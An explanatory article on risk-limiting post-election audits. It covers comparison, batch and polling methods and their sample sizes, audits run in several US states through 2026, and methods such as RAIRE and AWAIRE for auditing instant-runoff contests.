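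The Kaplan-Markov test, which Harold Kaplan devised, allows for errors. It uses an inflation factor γ, slightly above 1, that treats the worst possible error as slightly larger than two votes. After n draws, auditors calculate

P = (1 − m/2γ)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − 1/2γ)^o₁ × (1 − 1/γ)^o₂ × (1 + 1/2γ)^u₁ × (1 + 1/γ)^u₂]

where m is the diluted margin, o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements found, and u₁ and u₂ are the same for understatements. They can stop when P is no larger than the risk limit.

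With the usual γ of 1.03905 and a 10% margin, each draw multiplies P by 1 − 0.1/2.0781, or 0.95188. Dividing ln 20 by −ln 0.95188 gives 60.7, so auditors can stop after 61 ballots if they find no discrepancy.

| Overstatements found | Ballots needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61 |
| One of one vote | 75 |
| Two of one vote | 88 |
| One of two votes | 128 |
| Two of two votes | 194 |

A one-vote understatement reduces the required sample by about 8 ballots. With γ = 1.03905, a two-vote overstatement adds five times as many ballots as a one-vote overstatement. With γ = 1.1, auditors would need to check 65 ballots instead of 61 if they found no errors, but a two-vote overstatement would add about 52 ballots instead of 67.

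*Doing More With Less* studies a simpler test, in which auditors only note whether each CVR matches its ballot. A's win is safe if fewer than 5,000 of the 100,000 CVRs are wrong. The test also works for rules such as STV, provided someone can calculate a minimum number of wrong records needed to change the outcome. But it treats every mismatch as the worst kind, even one that took a vote from the winner. In simulations, it sometimes took about as much work as a standard comparison audit and sometimes much more.

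### Why a few batches can mean thousands of ballots

Many voting systems can't link each cast vote record (CVR) to its sheet of paper, but they can report subtotals for batches. In a batch-comparison audit, which *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes, auditors draw some batches, count them by hand and compare the results with the subtotals officials already reported. This requires staff to store the paper in the same batches. Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018), in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, point out that some counties report by precinct but don't sort their mail ballots by precinct, so staff have to pick out a precinct's ballots from many boxes.

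Some batches could contain more error than others, so auditors draw each batch with probability proportional to its largest possible overstatement. Suppose the 100,000 ballots are in 200 batches of 500. In one batch, the reported count is 350 votes for A and 150 for B. At worst, all 500 ballots were for B, so A's reported lead of 200 should have been a deficit of 500, an overstatement of 700 votes. A batch with a reported count of 200 for A and 300 for B could overstate A's lead by at most 400. The first batch is therefore 1.75 times as likely to be drawn.

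The largest possible overstatements across all 200 batches add up to 110,000 votes, which is the reported lead of 10,000 plus one vote for every ballot. Auditors divide the overstatement found in each drawn batch by the largest possible for that batch, and call the result the taint. If A lost, the actual overstatements add up to at least 10,000 votes, so the average taint is at least 1/11 and the chance of drawing a batch with no overstatement is at most 10/11. The chance of 32 such draws in a row is at most (10/11)³², or 4.7%.

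Auditors can therefore stop after 32 draws if none reveals an overstatement. Some draws will repeat a batch, so they count about 30 different batches, or about 15,000 ballots. They need this many because the errors may be concentrated in a small share of the batches. About 18 completely wrong batches of average size could account for almost all of the 10,000 votes, and counting any of the other 182 would reveal no errors.

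The number of draws depends on the margin, not on batch size, so 32 draws would require reading at most 1,600 ballots if the same ballots were in batches of 50. But small errors matter less when batches are large. A two-vote overstatement in the first batch has a taint of only 2/700 and raises P by about 0.3%, whereas the same error more than doubles the size of a ballot-level audit.

In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) report that Georgia counted 753,651 ballots in a batch audit of its 2024 presidential contest, which had a 2.2% margin. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, they cite estimates that batch comparison would require examining more than 500,000 ballots and ballot-level comparison about 1,200.

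### What each design needs

The working times below use Fuller and colleagues' assumptions of 35 seconds to find a ballot and 25 seconds to read one contest on it. The batch figures include only reading time. All figures are for audits in which the reported totals are right and the auditors find no errors.

| | Ballot polling | Batch comparison | Ballot-level comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
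| Ballot manifest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch subtotals | No | Yes, for batches that staff can find | No |
| CVRs linked to paper | No | No | Yes |
| Ballots read, 10% margin | About 600 | About 15,000 | 61 |
| Working time, 10% margin | 10 hours | About 100 hours | 1 hour |
| Ballots read, 1% margin | About 60,000 | About 78,000 | 622 |
| If the margin halves | Four times the sample | Twice the draws | Twice the sample |
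| What it reveals about voters | Votes on the sampled ballots | Every vote in a batch where all voters agree | Possibly every ballot's full set of choices, if officials publish the CVRs |

At a 1% margin, ballot-polling and batch-comparison audits would both require hand-counting nearly all the ballots in this contest. A ballot-level comparison audit would still need only a small sample, but it requires equipment that many places lack.

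Voters often feed their ballots into a scanner at the polling place, which drops them into a bin in no particular order to protect voters' privacy. Some scanners print a random identifier on each ballot, but staff must search through half the batch on average to find a given one. They could instead rescan every ballot in a fixed order, which means handling all the paper again. Places that scan ballots centrally can keep them in order from the start.

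### When the manifest takes longer than the audit

To make the manifest, staff normally count the ballots in each container. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes 3.11 seconds per ballot, or 86 hours for 100,000 ballots. That is far longer than the ballot-level audit itself. Staff have to handle mailed ballots individually anyway, so counting adds work mainly for ballots that voters scan themselves.

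Small mistakes in the manifest distort the sample. Suppose one batch holds 49 ballots, all for A, and another holds 51, all for B. If the manifest swaps the two sizes, a polling audit will draw from A's batch 51% of the time, and the sample will tend to show more votes for A, the loser.

Fuller and colleagues propose a faster check. Staff weigh or measure the stacks to estimate each batch's size, for example to within about 5%, and compare these estimates with the sizes the scanners reported. They then count a random sample of batches exactly, with larger batches more likely to be chosen. If the counts match, the scanners' sizes are probably accurate enough, and the audit uses a larger ballot sample to allow for the remaining uncertainty. For California at a 3% margin, staff would count about 21,000 ballots for the manifest instead of 16 million, and the ballot-level sample would grow from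 263 to 836. The whole audit would take an estimated 32 hours instead of nearly 14,000. These figures come from a cost model and have not been tested in a real audit.

The same paper also offers direct ballot selection, which avoids searching for identifiers. Auditors pick a paper ballot at random, read its identifier and look up the matching CVR. This creates a new risk, because an attacker could print one identifier on every ballot for B and link it to a single CVR that correctly shows B. Every ballot drawn would match its record, while the rest of the file could contain votes for A that belong to no ballot. Auditors therefore also look for repeated identifiers in the sample.

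That extra check makes the sample size depend on the size of the electorate. In simulations of a contest with 354,000 ballots and a 1% margin, direct selection needed about 20,000 ballots and polling needed 89,000. At a 3% margin the two methods needed about the same number, and at 10% polling needed far fewer.

### Contests with mixed equipment

A statewide contest may include some counties with linked CVRs and others with older machines that lack them. Colorado faced this problem after its first statewide audits in 2017. One crude solution is to sample every county as if it had CVRs and treat each ballot from a county without them as a two-vote overstatement. In the example contest, each such ballot would cancel the evidence from about 67 ballots without errors. The audit would tend towards a full count if the counties without CVRs held more than about 1.5% of the ballots.

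Lindeman and colleagues instead recommend a stratified audit, which divides the ballots into groups called strata and samples each independently. A hybrid audit uses ballot-level comparison in the newer counties and ballot polling in the older ones. If A lost, the overstatements in the two groups add up to at least 10,000 votes, but nobody knows how they are divided. The newer counties might account for 3,000 and the older ones for 7,000, or the reverse.

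For each possible division, auditors calculate a P-value for each group, which measures how compatible the sample is with an overstatement that large. They then combine the two P-values using Fisher's method. At a 5% risk limit, the product of the two must be below about 0.0087. Values of 0.02 and 0.30 would pass because their product is 0.006, even though the second is weak evidence alone. The audit can stop once every possible division passes.

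The Colorado proposal also describes a version without strata. It treats each ballot in a newer county as a batch of one and samples from all the batches together, with each batch's chance of being drawn proportional to its largest possible error. The older counties still have to count whole batches.

### Using batch subtotals without counting whole batches

*Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) proposes ONEAudit, which avoids those batch counts by creating an artificial CVR for every ballot that lacks a linked one. This works because only the total overstatement affects the outcome. Any set of records with the same totals overstates the margin by the same amount, so errors on individual ballots can cancel out.

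In the batch with 350 votes for A and 150 for B, A leads by 200 votes, or 0.4 per ballot. ONEAudit gives every ballot in the batch a record that shows a lead of 0.4 for A. An actual ballot for A adds one vote to A's lead, so the record understates the lead by 0.6. A ballot for B subtracts one vote, so the record overstates the lead by 1.4. If the subtotal is right, the understatements (350 × 0.6) and the overstatements (150 × 1.4) both total 210, so they cancel.

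Auditors can then sample individual ballots from the batch, as long as they know which subtotal each ballot belongs to. Where the system provides linked CVRs for some ballots, auditors use those records and averages for the rest in the same audit.

How much this saves depends on how much the batches differ. If nearly everyone in a batch voted for A, the average is close to most of the real votes, and the method works almost like ballot-level comparison. If every batch splits 55 to 45, the averages only repeat the overall result, and the sample is about as large as for polling. The mismatch test can't use these records, because almost none of them matches its ballot exactly.

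### Why batch comparison is difficult for IRV

Batch comparison requires batch subtotals that determine the outcome, as they do under a summable rule. Lindeman and colleagues note that Borda counts need only small changes to the method, but that IRV and STV are more complicated. For IRV with ten candidates, the subtotals for one batch could contain 5,110 numbers, which auditors would have to reproduce by hand.

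Assertions make shorter subtotals possible because each ballot has a fixed score for each assertion, and auditors can add up those scores within a batch. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections*, note that ONEAudit can use batch subtotals in this way with existing methods for auditing IRV. But auditors can choose the assertions only after they know the reported winner, so precincts could not post these totals when the polls close. Ballot-level comparison needs no subtotals because each CVR contains the voter's full ranking.

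## What have real audits found, and what can they not show?

Colorado passed an audit law in 2009 but didn't run its first audit until November 2017 because the technology took that long to develop, according to CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022). Colorado was the first state to run risk-limiting audits (RLAs) statewide, and its counties use ballot-level comparison. Teams from both parties read each sampled ballot without knowing what the machine recorded for it.

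In November 2022, 63 counties took part in Colorado's risk-limiting audit, which had a risk limit of about 3%. They found no mismatches in statewide contests. Kiowa, Lincoln and Routt counties, among others, found discrepancies in a local contest and had to draw more ballots. In Gilpin County, six people started at 9 a.m. and worked through lunchtime to check 61 ballots.

Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that auditors checked 289 of about 100,000 ballots from the June 2026 primary and found no discrepancies. The Republican on the county's certification board still refused to sign. He said his reasons had more to do with statewide election policies and the secretary of state.

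The Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2024) claims that no audit in the state had ever found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system. State officials certified the November 2026 results after another statewide audit, but KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026) doesn't give that audit's sample size or the number of discrepancies.

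### Pennsylvania, Georgia and Texas

Pennsylvania and Georgia use batch comparison. The Pennsylvania figures below come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audit Confirms Accuracy of 2023 Municipal General Election* (2023) and *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election* (2024). The Georgia figures come from WSB Radio's *Georgia Secretary of State releases audit report of Presidential election* (2024) and the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) and *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). Officials reported that all of these audits confirmed the outcome.

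| Audit | Contest | Batches counted | Hand count against machine count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania, November 2023 | Superior Court judge | 105 | 24 discrepancies in 201,715 votes |
| Pennsylvania, November 2024 | State treasurer | 55 | 6 discrepancies in over 37,000 ballots |
| Georgia, November 2024 | President | 442 | 381 batches identical |
| Georgia, May 2026 primary | US Senate (Republican) and governor (Democratic) | 706 | Over 99% agreement |
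| Georgia, June 2026 runoff | US Senate (Republican) and lieutenant governor (Democratic) | 401 | Over 99.99% agreement |

Another page from the Pennsylvania Department of State lists seven discrepancies for 2024 instead of six. According to both accounts, none changed more than two votes, and the causes were mistakes in the hand count or unclear marks on the paper.

A high percentage of agreement does not by itself confirm a winner. If a candidate leads by half a percentage point, the outcome could be wrong even with 99% agreement, provided the errors all favoured that candidate. Auditors have to compare the errors with the margin, as batch-comparison formulas do.

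Georgia also publicly committed to its data. On 28 May 2026, the day participants rolled dice to select the batches, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger posted a digital fingerprint of the file of batch totals. Anyone can download the file, compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the posted one.

After the November 2026 election, Pennsylvania audited the governor's race, the only contested statewide race on the ballot. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) announced that ten state employees rolled ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit seed and that counties had until 19 November to finish the audit. WPSU's *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (2026) reports that all counties had certified their results by 24 November, but it gives no figures from the audit.

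Texas began its first statewide RLA on 18 November, under two laws passed in 2021. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that Democrat James Talarico led Republican Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. If Texas used ballot polling with a 5% risk limit, confirming a lead that wide would take about 420 ballots on average. The state's announcement (Texas Border Business, 2026) says officials would check randomly selected paper ballots against the reported results. Both accounts cover the start of the audit and do not report its result.

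### Counting a fixed share by hand

Wyoming required counties to hand-count 5% of the ballots in certain races in 2026. All 23 counties confirmed the machine count, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit*. Campbell County found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to mistakes by the people counting. Most of the mistakes reported across counties involved ballots with too many marks or none. The work cost roughly $500 in Albany County and nearly $70 in Crook County, where two people did the counting.

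Pennsylvania counties also have to check 2% of their ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer, which is very little for a close contest. In November 2026, Democrat Brad Chambers won a Pennsylvania state House seat by 30 votes out of 28,560. If scanners had misread 16 of his opponent's votes as votes for him, the wrong candidate would have won. A random 2% sample would have missed all 16 ballots about 72% of the time. Lancaster County held a recount in that race.

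Tarrant County, Texas, checked far more ballots than the law required after a state Senate runoff in January 2026. At least 50 paid workers hand-counted about 95,000 ballots and found no machine errors, though they had to correct several of their own miscounts, according to KERA News' *Hand-counted audit of Senate runoff election draws scrutiny* (2026). The president of the local League of Women Voters objected to the expense. The elections administrator had argued that a single contest with a modest number of ballots was a good opportunity to show that the machines were reliable.

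### Software that rereads every ballot

As a second check, Georgia uses software to read images of all the ballots and compares the results with the official count. After the November 2026 election, this check found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots and confirmed the winners of all 1,155 contests, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). That is about one discrepancy per 20,600 ballots, or 99.995% agreement, although CBS News reports 99.999%.

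This check covers every contest, including local ones that no RLA examines. It can also detect a scanner that misreads QR codes, because the software reads the printed text. But nobody looks at the paper, so if a fault or an attacker altered the images, the software would read the altered version. Image review is a useful additional check, but it has no risk limit and cannot replace an RLA.

Officials have also used these reviews to defend Georgia's touchscreen ballot-marking devices. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) reports that in the May 2026 primary, the software found 143 discrepancies among 43,833 hand-marked ballots and 16 among more than 2 million machine-marked ones. The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reports that all 23 discrepancies in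 the June runoff were on hand-marked ballots. The state projected that a presidential election would have almost 17,000 discrepancies at the May rate and about 3,500 at the June rate. The difference suggests that a few tens of thousands of hand-marked ballots are a poor basis for either projection.

The comparison shows that software reads printed text more consistently than pen marks. Raffensperger also concludes that hand-marked ballots are more likely to misstate what the voter wanted, but the review could not test this because it compared two readings of the same paper and had no independent record of what any voter wanted. If a touchscreen printed the wrong name in both the text and the QR code, the review would find no discrepancy.

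### When voters don't read the printout

A hand count of printouts has the same limitation. Georgia's auditors read the printed words, as Homan (2026) explains, so they can catch a QR code that doesn't match the text, but not text that doesn't match the voter's choice.

How much this matters depends on how many voters check their printouts. Suppose everyone votes on touchscreens and the reported lead is 2.2 points, as it was in Georgia's 2024 presidential contest. If voters notice and correct altered votes at the 7% rate that Appel and Stark cite, an attacker would need to switch about 1.2% of the votes to turn a tie into that lead. About 1 voter in 1,200 would complain. The audit would then rely on the remaining altered printouts and would probably confirm the false result.

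Before Georgia introduced the machines statewide, Verified Voting (2019), a group that advocates paper ballots and audits, warned Raffensperger that a successful audit pilot would not show that the system was secure. It still saw value in practising audits, but thought that using the machines for all in-person voters made the risk of tampering or programming errors unacceptably high. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group, goes further, arguing that Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada do not conduct true RLAs, in part because machine-marked ballots are not a trustworthy record of what voters wanted. It says 30% of in-person voters in Pennsylvania must use such machines.

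Despite this objection, the hand counts can expose scanning errors and mistakes in adding up batches, which can happen without an attacker. But an RLA can show only that the paper supports the reported winner, so a state that relies on touchscreens needs other evidence that the printouts correctly record voters' choices.

Georgia's legislature has since moved towards hand-marked ballots. Senate Bill 3EX, passed in June 2026, created a committee to recommend a new system in which voters mark ballots printed on demand, according to Billard and Emerson (2026). The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027.

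### Accounting for the paper

Stark criticized Georgia's 2020 hand count of every presidential ballot for a different reason. The state called it a risk-limiting audit, but in *Georgia’s Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit*, he says it was not a good audit, though he accepts that it served a purpose. Workers found thousands of ballots that several counties had left out of the statewide results. The Nation's *Why Georgia’s Unscientific Recount ‘Horrified’ Experts* explains that counties could have avoided this by first comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters. Joe Biden still won, by 12,284 votes.

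Stark also disputed the estimate that an audit would need to sample 1.5 million ballots, and said his methods could have confirmed the result with 2,500. His figure fits a ballot-level comparison audit with a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point. At that margin and a 5% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would need about a million ballots on average. So the smaller sample was realistic only if officials could match electronic records to individual ballots.

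A simple comparison of voters and ballots revealed uncounted votes in Seminole County, Georgia, in November 2026. About 388 more people had checked in to vote than the county had reported as casting ballots, according to International Business Times UK's *'That Is Unacceptable:' Georgia Finds 388 Uncounted Votes*. Staff had overlooked a memory card. Adding its votes turned Democrat Harry James's 58-vote lead in a state House race into a 262-vote lead for Republican Gerald Greene. FOX 5 Atlanta's *How a 388-vote discrepancy changed who won a Georgia House seat* reports that the county corrected its results before certifying them.

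If staff had built the ballot manifest from the same incomplete upload, an RLA of that race could have missed the problem, because the sample could not have included any of the missing ballots. Raffensperger presents the discovery as evidence that Georgia's safeguards work. They did in this case, but the error was found through voter records, not by sampling the paper ballots.

North Carolina makes such checks a regular part of certification. After its 2026 primary, 44 of its 100 counties had exactly as many ballots as people recorded as voting, and no county was off by more than ten, according to Carolina Journal's *State board certifies 2026 primary, audits confirm accuracy* (2026). Officials also check whether early voters were still eligible on election day. About 80 absentee ballots were challenged, and officials removed between two thirds and three quarters of them. An RLA would have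 counted the removed ballots as valid if they had been in the piles it sampled.

These checks test whether the set of paper ballots is complete and whether eligible voters cast them. They cannot detect someone replacing 100 ballots with 100 others, so a compliance audit also examines seals and custody logs.

### Contests that nobody samples

An RLA provides evidence only about the contests it covers. In 2022, Georgia law required an audit of one contest, and Raffensperger chose his own re-election, which had the widest margin of any statewide race at 9.3 points. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2022) reported that he declined to audit the much closer US Senate race. Choosing a contest with a wide margin keeps the work manageable when auditors have to count whole batches, but it leaves closer races, where errors could most easily change the outcome, unchecked.

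Officials sometimes overstate what an audit shows. When the state announced the May 2026 image review, it said that both the review and the RLA had confirmed all 1,785 contests, although the RLA covered only two. The scanners that counted those two contests correctly could still have had the wrong candidate list loaded for a local race.

Georgia has extended its audits to more contests. Senate Bill 3EX requires audits of the contest at the top of the ballot, any contests for president, US Senate, US House, governor, lieutenant governor, secretary of state and attorney general, and one other statewide office. Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit* (2026) scheduled the county's part of the November audit for 13 to 17 November.

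Kansas concentrates extra checks on close races. In November 2026, its audits changed the totals by fewer than 100 votes across three statewide contests with margins of 5,600 to 11,100 votes, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026). They also added one vote to the winner's lead in a state House race decided by 70 votes. Officials traced the changes to voters who had circled a name or only partly filled in an oval.

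### When the audit disagrees with the result

An RLA's guarantee depends on officials replacing a wrong outcome when a full hand count exposes it. Georgia law leaves it unclear whether they must. The version of the code that Counsel Stack reproduces defines the risk limit as the largest chance that a wrong outcome "is not detected or corrected", which could mean that detecting the error is enough. But the same law describes an RLA as a way to limit the risk of certifying a wrong outcome, which supports a stricter reading that the error must also be corrected.

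Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* concludes it is unclear whether the audit's results are binding. Counties must finish the audit before final certification, which gives them time to correct a mistake, but the statute does not specify that the hand count prevails. In 2020 the full hand count confirmed the reported winner, and its totals did not replace the reported ones, so officials have not had to settle the question.

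Senate Bill 3EX is clearer about recounts. The secretary of state must order a full hand recount of certain statewide contests if the margin is 0.5% or less and the contest appears first or second on the ballot. The recount totals become official. The covered offices include governor but not US senator. If an RLA pointed to a wrong winner in a contest with a wider margin, the next step would still depend on the unresolved audit rules.

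## How can an instant-runoff winner be audited?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) is not summable because precincts must write their summaries before anyone knows the order of elimination. Auditors can still confirm an IRV winner from a sample of ballots because they begin after officials have named the winner. They need only a few true statements about the ballots that together rule out every other candidate.

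### Checking the winner without checking every round

Auditors could treat each round as a separate plurality contest and test whether the right candidate was eliminated. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019) show in *RAIRE* how much work this can waste. In one of their examples, A has 10,000 first choices, B has 6,000, C has 5,000, D has 500 and E has 499. E is eliminated first by a single vote. Confirming this by ballot polling at a 5% risk limit would take more than 13 million draws on average, so auditors would have to count all 21,999 ballots by hand. But if D had been eliminated first, E would have been next, and the rest of the count would have been the same.

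Auditors can instead treat D and E as one candidate with 999 votes, who is still far behind C. The expected sample then falls to about 1,400 ballots, the number needed to show that C had fewer votes than B. Auditors don't need to show this either, because A would also have won if B had been eliminated before C.

RAIRE, the method that Blom and colleagues propose, therefore tests only who won. It uses two types of assertion:

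- Candidate c cannot go out before candidate d. This is true if c's first choices alone outnumber all the ballots that rank d above c or list d but not c. While c is still in the count, d can never have more votes than that, and c can never have fewer than her first choices.
- Candidate c has more votes than candidate d when only a named set of candidates remains. If this is true, c cannot be the next to go out at that point.

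In the contest with 100 voters, 40 rank the candidates A, B, C; 35 rank B, A, C; 15 rank C, A, B; and 10 rank C, B, A. Four of the six possible elimination orders elect someone other than A, and two assertions rule out all four.

| First out, second out, winner | Assertion that excludes this order |
| --- | --- |
| C, B, A | None needed, A wins |
| B, C, A | None needed, A wins |
| A, B, C | A cannot go out before C (40 to 25) |
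| B, A, C | A cannot go out before C (40 to 25) |
| A, C, B | A cannot go out before C (40 to 25) |
| C, A, B | A beats B when only they remain (55 to 45) |

The diluted margins are 15% for the first assertion and 10% for the second. The same sample tests both, so the narrower margin determines the sample size. In a large contest with these proportions and a 5% risk limit, auditors would need about 600 ballots for a ballot-polling audit or 61 for a ballot-level comparison audit, the same as in a plurality contest with a 10-point lead. They do not need to confirm that C was eliminated before B, since A wins either way.

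### Searching the orders of elimination

Ten candidates can be eliminated in 3,628,800 orders, so RAIRE examines the orders in groups. It works backwards from the end of the count, first grouping the orders by winner. For each group that elects someone other than the reported winner, it looks for the assertion that rules out the whole group and is expected to need the smallest sample of ballots.

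In the contest with 100 voters, the assertion "A cannot go out before C" excludes both elimination orders in which C wins, and checking it by polling takes about 180 ballots. No single assertion excludes both orders in which B wins. "A cannot go out before B" is false, because A has 40 first choices and 45 ballots rank B above A. The program therefore splits these two orders by who comes second. If A comes second, the assertion that A beats B when only they remain excludes the order, and checking it takes about 600 ballots. If C comes second, A must have gone out before C, which the first assertion already rules out.

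With more candidates, the program keeps splitting groups by their last three finishers, then their last four, and so on, always working next on the group that takes the most ballots to exclude. An audit needs at least as many ballots as its hardest assertion, so once the program finds that excluding some complete order takes at least 600 ballots, it can accept any assertion that excludes another group with no more than 600, without looking for one that needs fewer. This technique, called branch and bound, lets the program skip most of the orders. If the program finds a complete order that only a full hand count could exclude, it stops and recommends that count.

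### Sample sizes in real elections

Blom and colleagues simulated audits of IRV contests from the United States and New South Wales. The table gives the average share of ballots that auditors would have to read at a 5% risk limit if the cast vote records (CVRs) contained no errors. The margin is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the winner.

| Contest | Candidates | Ballots | Margin | RAIRE, polling | RAIRE, comparison | Every elimination, comparison |
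| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 79,415 | 6,949 | 0.2% | 0.1% | Full count |
| Oakland council District 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 386 | 14.2% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 1,111 | 17% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 7 | 23,494 | 116 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Aspen council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 35 | Full count | 9.4% | Full count |
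| Gosford, New South Wales, 2015 | 6 | 48,259 | 102 | Full count | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The number of ballots an audit must check depends far more on the margin than on the number of candidates. Minneapolis had 36 candidates, but a comparison audit would have needed only about 80 ballots. The search for assertions took less than a minute in all but one of the contests, and never more than two and a half minutes.

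Errors in the cast vote records matter most in close contests. Blom and colleagues altered records at random and ran the comparison audits again. In the 2008 race for Pierce County executive, which had a margin of 0.65%, auditors needed about 0.2% of the ballots when 1% of the records were wrong and 19.7% when 5% were wrong. Raising the inflation factor γ from 1.1 to 1.3, so that each error found counts for less, reduced the 19.7% to 0.7%. In Gosford, where the margin was 0.2%, auditors had to read most of the ballots at the 5% error rate whichever γ they used.

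San Francisco held the first trial of an IRV risk-limiting audit after its district attorney's race in November 2019. According to *You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020), a sample of 200 ballots was enough to confirm the outcome among mail ballots at well under a 5% risk limit. Because the result covered only mail ballots, the trial is better evidence that staff can carry out the procedure than that the right candidate won.

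### Near-ties in early rounds

An audit doesn't need to settle a near-tie in an early round if the same candidate wins either way. In another example from Blom and colleagues, 10,000 voters rank the candidates A, B, C; 6,000 rank them B, A, C; and 5,999 rank them C, A, B. Only a full count could confirm that C was eliminated before B. But A's 10,000 first choices easily exceed the 6,000 ballots that rank B above A and the 5,999 that rank C above A. A sample of about 100 ballots in a polling audit, or 36 in a comparison audit, can confirm that A won.

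If the 6,000 voters rank B, C, A instead, the one-vote gap between B and C decides the election. If C is eliminated first, A gains 5,999 votes and wins. If B is eliminated first, her 6,000 ballots move to C, who beats A by about 12,000 to 10,000. The audit needs a full hand count whatever assertions it tests, because a single misread ballot could have changed the winner.

A close elimination decided Oakland's 2022 District 4 school board race. Mike Hutchinson was eliminated by 29 votes, which let Nick Resnick win. If officials had run a risk-limiting audit and read blank first columns as the charter requires, they would probably have ended up counting every ballot by hand and finding that Hutchinson had won. They might not have needed to draw any ballots, because under the charter's rule Hutchinson also won in the cast vote records. A program searching those records correctly could not have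 found a set of assertions that proved a win for Resnick.

### When the records lead to the wrong assertions

RAIRE uses the cast vote records (CVRs) to choose its assertions before auditors draw any ballots. If the records are wrong, an assertion can be false even though the right candidate won.

Suppose the software swaps the names of B and C in the records of the contest with 100 voters. The records then show 40 ballots for A, C, B; 35 for C, A, B; 15 for B, A, C; and 10 for B, C, A. RAIRE then chooses the assertions "A cannot go out before B", which holds in the records by 40 to 25, and "A beats C when only they remain", which holds by 55 to 45. But on the paper ballots, 45 voters rank B above A and only 40 put A first, so the first assertion is false. The audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which will confirm that A won. The error creates unnecessary work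 but does not increase the risk of confirming a wrong winner.

Auditors cannot use RAIRE where officials count by hand, as in most contests for Australia's lower houses, because there are no CVRs to search. They could use a Bayesian audit, which works for any voting rule. They combine the sample with prior assumptions about how people voted, simulate many complete elections, and stop when the reported winner loses in very few of them. But the share of simulated elections that the winner loses depends on those assumptions and is not a risk limit. *Ballot-Polling Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections with a Dirichlet-Tree Model* (2022) still listed a risk-limiting audit for IRV without CVRs as an open problem. It also listed audits of single transferable vote (STV) contests with more than two seats, the subject of *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2025).

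### AWAIRE, an audit that needs no vote records

In 2023 Ek and colleagues solved the IRV problem with a method called AWAIRE. For each elimination order that elects someone other than the reported winner, they list requirements, which are statements that must all be true if that order is correct. Refuting one requirement excludes the order. In the contest with 100 voters, the order A, C, B requires that B and C each have more first choices than A, and that B beat C once A is eliminated. Both first-choice requirements are false, but auditors without CVRs don't know that when they start.

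Auditors keep a running figure for each requirement, much as in BRAVO, and it grows when the sampled ballots contradict the requirement. They cannot simply exclude an order as soon as one of its figures reaches 20, because every extra requirement is another chance to be misled by luck. AWAIRE therefore combines them into a single figure for the order:

1. Before each draw, auditors give each requirement a weight, using only the ballots they have already seen.
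2. After the draw, they work out how much the new ballot multiplies each requirement's figure.
3. They multiply the order's figure by the weighted average of those multipliers.

If the order is correct, each multiplier averages at most 1, and so does any weighted average of them. By Ville's inequality, the order's figure then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The audit stops once the figure has reached 20 for every order that elects someone other than the reported winner. Testing hundreds of orders doesn't raise the risk, for the same reason that testing many assertions doesn't.

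Suppose the figure is 4 for "C has more first choices than A" and 2 for "B has more first choices than A", and the next ballot puts B first. That ballot gives no evidence about whether C has more first choices than A, so the first figure stays at 4, but the second is multiplied by 0.9. If auditors weight the two requirements in proportion to their figures, two thirds and one third, the order's figure falls by 3.3%. If they put all the weight on the requirement with the largest figure, the order's figure doesn't change.

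Ek and colleagues found that putting all the weight on the largest figure gave the smallest samples on average in 71 contests from New South Wales. They also found that knowing the easiest requirements in advance, instead of having to discover them during the audit, never cut the average sample by more than 45%.

A follow-up study, *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2024), tried many more weighting schemes, including one from research on how investors should divide their money among stocks, which treats each requirement as a stock. Schemes that concentrated on the most promising requirement did best again, and the study recommends the simple rule of putting the weight on the requirement with the largest figure. For the underlying ALPHA test, it suggests assuming a share of 51% at the start and giving that assumption the weight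 of 200 earlier draws. This is a compromise, because more weight helps in very close contests but less weight slightly reduces the number of ballots to check in landslides.

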